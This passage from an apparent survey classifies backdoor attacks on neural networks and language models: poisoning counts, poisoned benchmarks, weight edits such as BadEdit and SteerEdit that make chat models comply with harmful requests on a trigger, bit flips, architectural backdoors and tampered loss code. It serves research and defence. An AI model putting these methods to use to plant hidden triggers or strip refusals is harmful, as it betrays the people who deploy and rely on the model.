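Later experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies greatly with what the backdoor does. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent 161 times to send out a user's credentials when the date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The rate mattered in one respect, since most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

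Hu and colleagues report the clearest evidence that 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold. Their backdoor had to make an agent run a harmful command and had to survive the developer's later clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. With 50,000, it reached 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion weights, even though they gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one harmful command as success. These were single runs, and they do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a much simpler behaviour and did not test whether it survived realistic later training.

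Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same amount of text with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and the attack success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-weight model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-weight one when training changed only an adapter.

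The poisoning rate is still the natural measure when the attacker wants to do general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining data and found that the decline in the models' ability to predict clean text followed a power law in the poisoning rate. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, so clean data counteracts it much less.

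All of these counts refer to examples that reach the training run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual filters. Together these rates give a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot more work than writing 250 documents, though Graf and colleagues consider it feasible with automated posting. They also found that rewriting web text with a language model, as some developers do, removes gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used but keeps about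 two-thirds of false claims.

### Benchmarks that carry poison

An attacker can avoid most of this loss by giving developers a reason to use the data. Developers compare their models on public benchmarks and look for training data that raises their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who publishes a benchmark, or a training set for an existing one, that improves the score and inserts a backdoor. The study tested five versions of the attack on three tasks and two small language models. All 30 combinations raised the score, and attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

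Some of the gains are unsurprising, because in several versions the developer trained on the test questions. In the more worrying version, the training set was poisoned but the benchmark was not. Scores still rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, so a developer who checked the data against that benchmark would have seen a real improvement. In other versions the developer had a language model rewrite the poisoned questions and then removed any that were too similar to the originals. Triggers made of rare words disappeared in the rewriting, but triggers based on a question's topic or the format of its answers survived.

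The poisoning rates here were between 2% and 10%, thousands of times higher than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset can poison any share of it with little extra effort, and the rate mainly affects how likely a reader is to notice. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not test whether developers would adopt the data. When they trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time.

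### What the attacker leaves behind and cannot see

Poisoning a benchmark is still data poisoning, because the developer runs the training and holds the poisoned examples. Any copy of the dataset contains the evidence, though recognising it may take some skill. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so most of the examples with a low loss after training are poisoned. When Wu, Hong and colleagues tried an existing filter that looks for examples with a high loss, it therefore missed nearly all the poisoned ones.

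The attacker cannot test the victim's model before its release. They can try the attack on their own models, but the result may not carry over even to another run of the same training recipe. When Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-weight model three times with different seeds, the attack success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. In one set of four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in the seed, it ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while the training loss was almost identical. Pallakonda and colleagues assume an attacker who trains and publishes the model and could discard a failed run and try again, whereas an outsider who poisons the data has to accept the result of the trainer's run.

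The honest trainer can also act as a defender. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. A trainer who finds suspicious examples can remove them and retrain. This defense depends on the trainer keeping the data and having the time and money to search it.

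## Direct changes to a model's weights or architecture

Unlike an outsider who poisons data, an attacker who changes a finished model can check that the trigger works before handing the model over. In the pure case of direct model modification, someone with write access changes the weights θ or the architecture A, and nobody trains the model on poisoned examples at any stage. For a finished model, the attack is one step:

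(A, θ) → (A′, θ′)

An honest trainer may have produced θ from clean data, so a search of the training set would find nothing.

Attackers who modify a model directly have different kinds of write access. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can change the weights at any time before deployment, such as a malicious supplier, an insider or an intermediary who passes the file on. Other attackers can write only to the memory of a running computer, or only to the code that defines the architecture.

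### A backdoor in one unit

Suppose a small network classifies photographs as cat, dog or bird by giving each class a score and choosing the highest. Pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker wants any photograph with a white pixel in each of its four corners to come out as "bird". One unit inside the network can do this if it computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3.5)

where x₁ to x₄ are the corner pixels, and if the network then adds 40h to the score for "bird". The table follows one photograph of a dog, assuming that the corner pixels have no other effect on the scores.

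| Corner pixels | Sum | h | Dog score | Bird score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Dog |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Dog |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 | Dog |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 6 | 21 | Bird |

Whenever the four pixels add up to 3.5 or less, h is 0 and the network gives the same scores as before the attack. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same unless ordinary photographs have white corners. For example, the network would classify all product photographs on a white background as birds, but handwritten digits on a dark background would never activate the unit.

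The attacker can build this unit in three ways. Trained networks often contain units that contribute almost nothing, and the first way is to overwrite the weights going into and out of one of them, which changes only θ. The second is to add a new unit, which changes both A and θ. The third is to write the sum and the threshold into the model's code as a calculation with no adjustable numbers, which changes only A. All three versions give the same answers on every photograph, but they differ in where someone would have to look to find them and in how retraining affects them.

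Backdoors in real models can be nearly this simple. In one of 18 experiments in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited another model's weights and put the backdoor into a single neuron, changing 0.0005% of the weights.

### Rewriting one association in a language model

Text has no equivalent of four fixed corner pixels, so an attacker needs another way to find the right weights in a language model. The usual method comes from research on correcting facts in trained models. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which transforms the model's internal state at one position in the text. The first half of the block turns that state into a list of numbers k, and the second half multiplies k by a matrix of weights W to give v = Wk. Researchers who edit models treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. For example,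 the key might represent "the capital of France", and the value would then push the model towards "Paris".

Rank-one editing, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes the value stored under one key. If k\* is the key and v\* the new value, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk\* = 1. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any key with uᵀk = 0, the added part vanishes and the layer does what it did before. The name comes from the added part, a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one.

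Suppose each key has two numbers and W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Ordinary keys point along (1, 0), and the attacker wants to change the value for the key (0, 1) to (5, 0). With u = (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (2, 5) and (0, 0). The key (0, 1) now gives (5, 0), and the key (1, 0) still gives (2, 0). But a key in between, such as (1, 0.1), gives (2.5, 0) where it used to give (2, 0.1), so the edit has side effects on any key that partly resembles the edited one. Real editing methods keep these side effects small by choosing u using statistics of the keys that ordinary text produces.

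A backdoor needs more than one such edit, because the key for a trigger word depends on the words around it and the backdoor has to work in all kinds of sentences. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 15 short examples of a task and made a second copy of each, with a rare word inserted and the answer changed. They computed a key and a target value for each altered example, then solved for one change to the weights that fitted all of them. They also computed keys and values for the 15 unaltered examples, so that the edit would preserve the right answers on those.

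The experiments used two models that were already old in 2024, GPT-2-XL with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. The edits changed three layers, about 2% of the weights in the smaller model and 3% in the larger.

| Task | Attack success rate, GPT-2-XL | Attack success rate, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting news by topic | 99.95% | 100% |
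| Stating a person's mother tongue | 99.84% | 99.97% |
| Giving an opinion on a topic | 96.40% | 96.92% |

The edit took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and a little over six for GPT-J. Li, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the same 15 examples, following *BadNets*. The fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 73.65% on film reviews, and its share of exactly right answers on an unrelated reading test fell from 44.5% to 33.4%. The edited model scored 44.3% on the same test.

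Accuracy on clean film reviews stayed at 57.80% after the edit, but this is weak evidence of stealth because guessing would score about 50%. A second test, with a few worked examples in the prompt, is more convincing. The original model scored 86.12% and the edited one 86.08%.

The trigger for such an edit could be a subject rather than a specific word. The key is part of the model's internal state, so if texts on one subject produce similar keys, an attacker could in principle edit the value stored under what those keys have in common. The backdoor would then respond to the subject, whatever words the user chose. It would be harder to confine to its trigger than a backdoor that responds to a rare string of letters, because neighbouring subjects also have similar keys. Reese and colleagues list abstract concepts and conversational context among the newer kinds of trigger, and consider them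 one reason why older detection methods no longer work on large language models. Many of those methods search for a particular string, but a concept can be expressed in many different ways.

### Compiling a steering direction into the weights

Early backdoor edits to chat models were designed to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, by making it begin its answer with a word such as "Sure". Yin and colleagues found that a model edited this way would often agree in its first sentence and then refuse or give harmless advice. The edit had changed the opening of the answer but not the model's tendency to refuse.

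Their own method, SteerEdit, changes the tendency. It builds on activation steering, in which someone adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. To find the list, they averaged the internal states that harmless requests produce, averaged those that harmful requests produce, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, z, points from refusing towards complying. Adding z at run time affects every request, however, and requires control of the program that runs the model. SteerEdit puts the same addition into the weights and makes it depend on the trigger. It looks for a change Δ to the matrix W such that

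- Δk is close to αz for keys that the trigger produces
- Δk = 0 for keys from ordinary text

where α sets the strength. The second condition restricts Δ to what mathematicians call the null space of the ordinary keys. In the example with two numbers per key, ordinary keys used only the first number, so an edit that responded only to the second could not affect them. Keys in real models have thousands of numbers, and ordinary text makes little use of some combinations of them. SteerEdit treats the least used combinations as if they were unused, so the condition holds only approximately.

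Yin and colleagues tested three chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, the table gives the share of harmful requests in one benchmark that received a usable answer.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

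Without the null-space condition, the edited Llama-3 answered 65.5% of the harmful requests with the trigger and 63.7% without it. The edit had removed the model's refusals whether or not the trigger was present, which anyone would notice by asking a harmful question. The condition on ordinary keys made the edit a backdoor by tying its effect to the trigger. It also protected the model's other abilities, since average performance on three general benchmarks was 98.6% of the original with the condition and 61.2% without it.

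On Qwen2.5, however, ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples gave 51.6% with the trigger and only 0.8% without it, better than SteerEdit on both measures, although it reduced the model's general ability more. The main advantage of editing is that it takes little compute and data. SteerEdit needs no training run, and its results were stable with as few as 16 example prompts.

### Flipping bits in a running model

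An attacker can also change weights after the owner has deployed the model. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and flipping a single bit can turn a small positive weight into a large negative one. In a common eight-bit format, for example, 00000101 stands for 5, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123.

A survey by Li and colleagues reports an attack by Rakin and colleagues on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack inserted a backdoor by flipping 84 of the 88 million bits that store the model's weights, about one bit in a million. Later work reduced the number of flips. Random flips would not insert a backdoor, so the attacker must know the weights well enough to find the bits that matter, and then reach those bits in memory.

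If a backdoor exists only in memory, restarting the program normally removes it by reloading the original weights from disk. SteerEdit and BadEdit put the backdoor in the model file itself, so every copy of the file also contains it.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Early architecture attacks changed a finished model by attaching a separately trained module or replacing a narrow slice of the network. Li and colleagues also describe an attack that added a trigger detector and a conditional rule that overrides the model's output.

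Some of these parts contain learned weights, which are lost if a user discards all the weights and trains the model again. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, asked whether a backdoor could survive such retraining. They connected the input image directly to a late layer through a fixed calculation that gives a large number when a small checkerboard of black and white pixels is present and a number near zero otherwise. The late layer adds the result to its ordinary values, so when the checkerboard is present, the large number outweighs whatever the rest of the network has computed.

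To test it, they gave a simulated user three image classifiers: one with a *BadNets* backdoor, one with a backdoor that the attacker had written into the weights by hand, and one with the altered architecture. The user reset all the weights to random values and trained each classifier on a new task, recognising 12 celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the first two than on a model that never had a backdoor. It reduced the third classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing, and in the examples they show, that classifier identified every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith.

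The attacker had not chosen Will Smith as the answer. An attacker who doesn't know the user's final weights can disrupt the late layer but cannot predict which answer will result. The altered network was also slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues state that the backdoor survives training only if the path from the input through the detector contains no trainable weights. A detector that occasionally responds to ordinary images causes errors during training, and training reduces errors by adjusting whatever weights it can, including any that could cancel the detector. They saw this happen when they used a program to search for architectures with a backdoor. The program found some, but the trigger had only a small effect, and further training removed the backdoor within a few passes through the data.

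Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They built logic gates, the elementary yes-or-no operations of a computer, out of fixed operations that neural networks already use. Logic gates can be combined to test for any pattern, so the attacker is free to choose the trigger. Let d(x) be a detector that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the scores of the honest part of the network. One of their constructions is

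f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

Without the trigger, f\*(x) = f(x), but with it every score is 0, whatever weights training has produced inside f. The backdoor therefore provably survives training, provided that the user keeps the architecture as supplied and the trigger reaches the detector unchanged. Other versions raise the score of a class the attacker chooses, much as the corner-pixel unit does.

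Langford and colleagues sorted the possible designs into 12 types and built all 12. Each reached a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy. Most needed only a few extra lines of code, with a median of nine, and made the model about 5% slower, but one made it more than a hundred times slower.

Language models can have such backdoors too. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a module that does not depend on the model's weights and adds random noise to the model's internal values when a trigger word appears.

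An architecture backdoor can survive complete retraining if its trigger detector and the detector's effect on the output both work for any weights. A trained module attached to a finished model does not meet this condition.

### Whether weights and architecture belong together

Cerreta and Costa group changes to the weights with changes to the architecture, which makes some sense because both kinds of attacker modify the model directly and neither needs the training data. But as the corner-pixel unit showed, the same backdoor can be put in either the weights or the architecture, and its location affects almost everything that happens afterwards.

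The architecture attacker may not even have a finished model to change. Langford and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only the file that defines the architecture. The victim downloads that file, trains the model from scratch on clean data, and produces the weights honestly:

θ = Train(A′, θ₀, D, C, s, ε)

An attacker who modifies a model's architecture supplies one input to someone else's training run and never sees the result. The same is true of a stranger who adds doctored photographs to a public dataset. In this respect, the architecture attacker is more like a data poisoner than like someone who edits a model's weights.

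The traces also differ. When Langford and colleagues trained models with and without their backdoors from the same random seed, the finished weights were identical to the last bit, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. The detector outputs exactly 0 on every training image and therefore has no influence on training.

People can read a model's architecture, and Reese and colleagues consider backdoors there easier to find than those in the weights. Langford and colleagues tested how well people find them, using 11 students from one university department, including five doctoral students. They told the students that the code might contain a backdoor and gave them two minutes to review each model. The students found the backdoor in 37% of 30 reviews of altered models, and raised suspicions about harmless parts in 40% of 25 reviews of clean ones. Langford and colleagues call these results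 anecdotal because the group was so small. Two minutes is also much less than a serious security review would take. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites the 37% as a finding about "professional reviewers", which overstates it.

Programs can also read architectures. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged public model files, including one called SoccerTwos, for structures that resemble architecture backdoors. Nobody has publicly shown that a trigger activates any of them, so these cases don't contradict the TrojAI teams' statement that nobody is seeing hidden triggers in the wild. But they show that people who can read a suspicious structure still may not be able to tell whether it is malicious.

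Some attacks use both places at once. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put a trigger detector T(x) into the code of models that answer questions about images. T(x) is 1 if the trigger word appears in the question and 0 otherwise. One layer then computes

h′ = h + s·T(x)

where h is the layer's ordinary internal state and s is a steering direction, here towards refusing. The detector is part of the architecture, while s is stored in the same file as the weights, as a constant that training does not adjust. With the trigger, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every harmless question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% of them in one and 99.8% in the other. Accuracy without the trigger did not change.

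SteerEdit changes a model's internal state in nearly the same way as the attack by Briglia and colleagues, adding a direction when a trigger is present, but it does so entirely with edited weights. Grouping attacks by their effect on the computation would put the two together, whereas comparing architectures would reveal only the attack by Briglia and colleagues. Their detector would survive retraining from scratch because it has no trainable weights, but the direction s probably would not keep its meaning. They computed s from the original model's internal states, and a retrained model would probably represent refusal in a different direction.

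Childress and colleagues argue that architecture backdoors need separate treatment because neither cleaning the data nor resetting the weights removes them. This argument is convincing for anyone who has to find or remove a backdoor, and three headings (data, weights and architecture) are more useful to them than two. Grouping weights with architecture is useful mainly for describing what an attacker does without touching the data.

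### Edits that use poisoned examples

BadEdit raises a different difficulty because it begins by making poisoned examples. Its 15 altered texts each have a trigger and a wrong answer, like the examples in a poisoned dataset. For each text, Li, Li and colleagues look for the target value that makes the wrong answer most likely. Methods of this kind do this with gradients, which training also uses to decide how to adjust weights. These similarities make Zhao and colleagues' decision to file BadEdit under fine-tuning seem less odd.

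Direct modification could be defined as changing a model without using gradients. Liu and colleagues compare earlier methods partly on this basis, classing SteerEdit as gradient-free and BadEdit as only partly so, because BadEdit uses gradients to find target values but does not fine-tune the model. A rule that excluded any use of gradients would therefore count SteerEdit as direct modification but not BadEdit.

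That rule is not very reliable. Both methods end by using a formula to solve a least-squares problem, which means finding the change to the weights that brings the layer's outputs as close as possible to the desired values. An attacker could solve the same problem by gradient descent, in many small steps, and get practically the same weights. Whether the edit counted as direct would then depend on which solver the attacker used. Fitting a line to points is also a least-squares problem, and statisticians readily call that training a model, so even SteerEdit involves training in a broad sense. SteerEdit also needs texts that contain the trigger, but not wrong answers to go with them.

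A better test is whether the attacker trains the model on poisoned examples, repeatedly changing the weights based on the loss on its answers. BadEdit instead uses its examples to calculate what one small part of the network should output, then writes the weights that produce that output. It therefore counts as direct model modification, though it is close to the boundary. A method that repeated the calculation for every layer and thousands of examples would be hard to tell from fine-tuning.

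Usage in the literature does not settle the matter. Li, Li and colleagues describe the *BadNets* approach as "directly adjusting its parameters on a poisoned dataset", which is ordinary training. They also point out that defences that search a dataset for poisoned examples do not apply to BadEdit, because the 15 examples never leave the attacker's computer. The same would be true if the attacker had fine-tuned the model on all 67,349 film reviews in the dataset and released only the weights.

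## When a supplier trains on poisoned data, and other cases that fit both sides or neither

A supplier who fine-tunes a model on poisoned film reviews and releases only the weights has used data poisoning, but the buyer receives a tampered model. The categories of data poisoning and direct model modification may therefore overlap. They may also not cover every attack, because attacks on the training procedure, such as altering the loss calculation, do not clearly fit either one.

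Whether a supplier's training on poisoned data fits both categories or neither depends partly on how strictly one defines them. If either the method or the delivery is enough to classify an attack, it fits both. If both must match the category, it fits neither, because data poisoning then requires an honest trainer and direct model modification excludes training on poisoned examples.

### The malicious trainer in *BadNets*

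The attacker in *BadNets* is someone to whom a user outsources training. The user sends training data and a description of the architecture, and the trainer returns a set of weights. The user accepts them if the model does well enough on test examples that the trainer has not seen. Gu and colleagues let the trainer produce the weights in almost any way, including adding examples, changing the training settings or setting the weights "by hand", but the trainer cannot change the architecture because the user has specified it.

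The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the trainer cannot add one to the user's architecture. The trainer instead has to find weights that make that architecture do the work of both networks. This is why Gu and colleagues poisoned the data: they found the weights by training on poisoned examples, which never had to reach the user.

In some of the digit experiments, they also had to change the step size or batch size before the training error would converge, which an outsider who poisons a dataset could not do. In terms of the training formula, they changed the settings C as well as the data D.

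BadNets describes an experiment with road signs that combined data poisoning with direct weight edits. The researchers trained a detector for US signs on poisoned images and found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the weights going into those neurons by up to 100, then retrained part of the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a downstream user might. Multiplying by 20 lowered the retrained detector's accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, and from 74.9% to 68.3% on ordinary signs. Even a classification based purely on method would have to list this backdoor twice, under poisoning and under direct modification.

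Surveys disagree about where *BadNets* belongs. Gao and colleagues list it under both outsourcing and pretrained models. Li and colleagues treat it as the template for nearly all later poisoning attacks, and say its attacker releases a poisoned dataset to victims who train their own models. Wu and colleagues put it under data poisoning, which they reserve for attackers who can manipulate only the training data, but the attacker in the original paper, who trains the model, could manipulate everything except the architecture.

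Much of the disagreement over how to classify BadNets arises because the name refers to both a paper and an attack method. The paper considers a malicious trainer, but anyone who can add examples to a dataset can use the method. Gao and colleagues classify BadNets by the scenario in the paper, while Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues classify it by the method.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides backdoor attacks into "model-supply" and "poisoning-based". Its model-supply attacker fully controls training and inserts the backdoor before releasing the model, which is almost exactly the situation in *BadNets*. Yet the paper credits *BadNets* with introducing the poisoning-based category. A supplier who trains on poisoned data fits both categories, because the paper defines poisoning mainly by how the attacker creates the backdoor and model supply by how it reaches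 the victim.

Another early paper, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), also considered a malicious supplier, in this case a vendor who sells a trained network with hidden malicious behaviour. Kurita and colleagues called their attack "weight poisoning", and Li and colleagues classify it inconsistently. Their introduction lists it under transfer learning, as an alternative to poisoning the training samples, but they later discuss it in their chapter on poisoning.

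### Training data made from a finished model

A supplier does not need the original training data to train a backdoor into someone else's model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who downloads a published model, for example one that recognises faces, and has none of the photographs behind it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and a well-connected neuron inside the network. A program then adjusts the pixels within the logo until the neuron responds strongly. In one example, its value rose from 0.1 to 10.
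2. The attacker makes substitute training images. A program starts from an average of many faces and adjusts it until the model is nearly certain that it shows a particular person, then repeats this for every person the model knows. The results usually look nothing like the people concerned.
3. The attacker uses each image twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the label of a chosen target. Retraining on these pairs changes only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

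If D_g is the set of generated images, the new weights are

θ′ = Train(A, θ, D_g, C, s, ε)

where θ is the finished set of weights from the original training. Half of D_g is poisoned, but the original dataset stays clean, so an inspector who searched it would find nothing.

Liu, Ma and colleagues tested this attack on five networks, built for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, classifying the attitude of sentences, and driving. The trigger worked on about 97% of inputs, and errors on ordinary inputs rose by 2.35% on average. The attack took minutes to hours, while the original training took weeks or months.

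They had also tried and abandoned a direct edit. They looked for neurons that responded to an arbitrary logo and increased the weights connecting those neurons to the output. The face model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 78% to 65%, and the trigger worked only 64% of the time. They explain that many neurons respond slightly to an arbitrary logo but none has a strong effect. Later editing methods such as BadEdit do much better, so this failure is weak evidence against direct editing in general.

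The finished attack is a case of training by the supplier, although the attacker did not train the original model. Gao and colleagues discuss it under pretrained models but add that it strictly belongs partly to outsourcing, because the attacker expects the victim to use the model unchanged. Li and colleagues classify it as poisoning, describing it as the first attack to optimise its trigger and an example of one carried out without access to the training set. Wu and colleagues classify it as "training controllable".

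Wu and colleagues therefore separate the Trojaning Attack from *BadNets*, even though both original papers describe an attacker who trains on poisoned examples and delivers the resulting model. The separation makes sense if they sort attacks by the least access each requires. The *BadNets* attack requires only the ability to add examples to the dataset, whereas the Trojaning Attack requires access to the model itself to generate the trigger and the training images.

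The attacker and the victim can each do part of the training that creates a backdoor. Gao and colleagues describe a "latent backdoor" by Yao and colleagues, in which the attacker temporarily adds a new person as a class in a face recognition model, trains the model to represent the trigger internally much as it represents that person, and then removes the class. The association remains in the weights, but the backdoor has no target until a downstream user unknowingly completes it by adding the same person to the model while fine-tuning on clean photographs.

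### Altered loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed an attack for someone who can change only the code that calculates the loss. This attacker knows roughly what the model is for but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

For each batch of training examples x with labels y, the altered code calculates the ordinary loss ℓ_m. It also makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger, changes their labels and calculates a backdoor loss ℓ_b on the copies. It then returns a mixture of the two:

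ℓ = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_b

The rest of the training program adjusts the weights to reduce ℓ, as it would with any loss. An optional third term helps the model evade known defences.

Choosing α₀ and α₁ is difficult because good values depend on the data and the model. If α₁ is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does badly at its ordinary task. The attacker does not run the training and so cannot try several values. The code therefore calculates the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, and chooses the mixture with the shortest combined gradient. The two coefficients must be non-negative and add up to 1.

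Suppose a model has two weights, the ordinary loss has gradient (1, 0), and the backdoor loss has gradient (0, 2). The shortest mixture of these gradients has coefficients α₀ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.2, which gives (0.8, 0.4). A small step against this combined gradient reduces both losses at the same rate, whereas equal coefficients would reduce the backdoor loss four times as fast as the ordinary one.

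The method can insert elaborate backdoors. In one demonstration, a model that counted the faces in a photograph also secretly identified particular people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value, so the tests would not have caught the change.

This attack is hard to classify because its poisoned examples exist only in memory during training. If D means the stored dataset, the attacker changed only C, and the attack is neither data poisoning nor direct model modification. If D means whatever examples the network trains on, the attack is data poisoning, and the trainer produces the backdoor unwittingly. The first definition seems better for a defender, who can search files on a disk but would not normally record every batch.

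Gao and colleagues give code poisoning its own heading. Li and colleagues discuss this attack among the invisible poisoning attacks and describe it as "poisoning the loss computation", which applies the word "poisoning" to code as well as data. Wu and colleagues call it "training controllable". The attacker influences every batch but cannot choose the dataset, tune the settings or discard a failed run, and so does not control the data or the training process in the ordinary sense.

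### Genuine examples in a chosen order

The attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) uses no poisoned examples, even in memory. It relies on the order of the training batches, which affects the network's final weights because the network adjusts them after each small batch.

The order of training examples can change a model's final weights, even if the model has only one weight, w. Suppose w starts at 0 and each training step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. Example P has gradient w − 1, and example Q has gradient 4w. Training on P and then Q moves w to 0.1 and then back to 0.06. Training on Q and then P leaves w at 0 and then moves it to 0.1.

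Inserting a backdoor takes more than shuffling. The training program combines the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so two quite different batches can change the weights in nearly the same way. Shumailov and colleagues calculated the gradient that a batch with poisoned examples would produce. They then sampled genuine examples at random, looking for ones whose combined gradient was close to it. If X̂ is the poisoned batch and X a batch of genuine examples, the attacker wants the X that makes this distance small:

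‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖

The network then trains on X, and its weights change roughly as if it had trained on X̂. A larger dataset helps the attacker because it offers more combinations to choose from.

The test used a classifier of small photographs. Ordinary poisoning had an attack success rate of 99%. An attacker who could see the model and choose the batches reached 91% (±13 percentage points). An attacker who could not see the model, and had to train a substitute on the same batches, reached 68% (±19). The attack is weaker and much less predictable than poisoning, but every image and label used to train the victim's network is genuine.

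In the attacks that Shumailov and colleagues describe, the victim runs the training on a clean dataset. The attacker needs control of something between the dataset and the network, such as the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that draws the batches. They point out that these attacks change neither the dataset nor the architecture. The attacks do not edit finished weights either, so they have no obvious place in the two-part division.

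Li and colleagues nevertheless classify the attack as clean-label poisoning. They define a poisoned sample as a modified training sample, so by their definition the attack has a poisoning rate of zero. Their choice is easier to defend if the order of the examples counts as part of D, as it does in the training formula. But if the attack works by altering the sampling program, saying that the attacker changed C is just as accurate.

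### Tampered random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can insert a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The supplier still uses the customer's data and runs the agreed training algorithm faithfully.

Their main proof of this kind covers classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features. Such a classifier passes an input through a large set of randomly chosen cosine waves, learns only how much weight to give each wave, and answers 1 or −1. The dishonest supplier draws the waves from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Moving an input a short distance in that direction shifts each wave by some number of full cycles plus roughly half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every wave and therefore the classifier's answer.

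The theorem assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which roughly means that no efficient program can distinguish random points from points with a faint periodic pattern in one unknown direction. Under this assumption, there is a training procedure that produces a classifier h and a secret key such that:

- anyone with the key can efficiently turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h(x′) = −h(x)
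- no efficient program can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier appreciably better than by guessing, even if it has the complete model, the training data and the random numbers

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The hardness of the underlying problem follows from that of certain lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. If someone found an efficient way to solve the underlying problem, the guarantee would fail.

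Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random units, assuming that Sparse PCA, a problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, is hard to solve. Neither proof covers the deep networks in common use, so the researchers' remark that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad when an inspector can read the weights.

Another construction works for any classifier, but its guarantee is weaker. The supplier adds to a finished model a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. People who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original, but the guarantee does not cover someone who reads the model's code. This attack needs no training data and changes a finished model, so it is a clear case of direct model modification.

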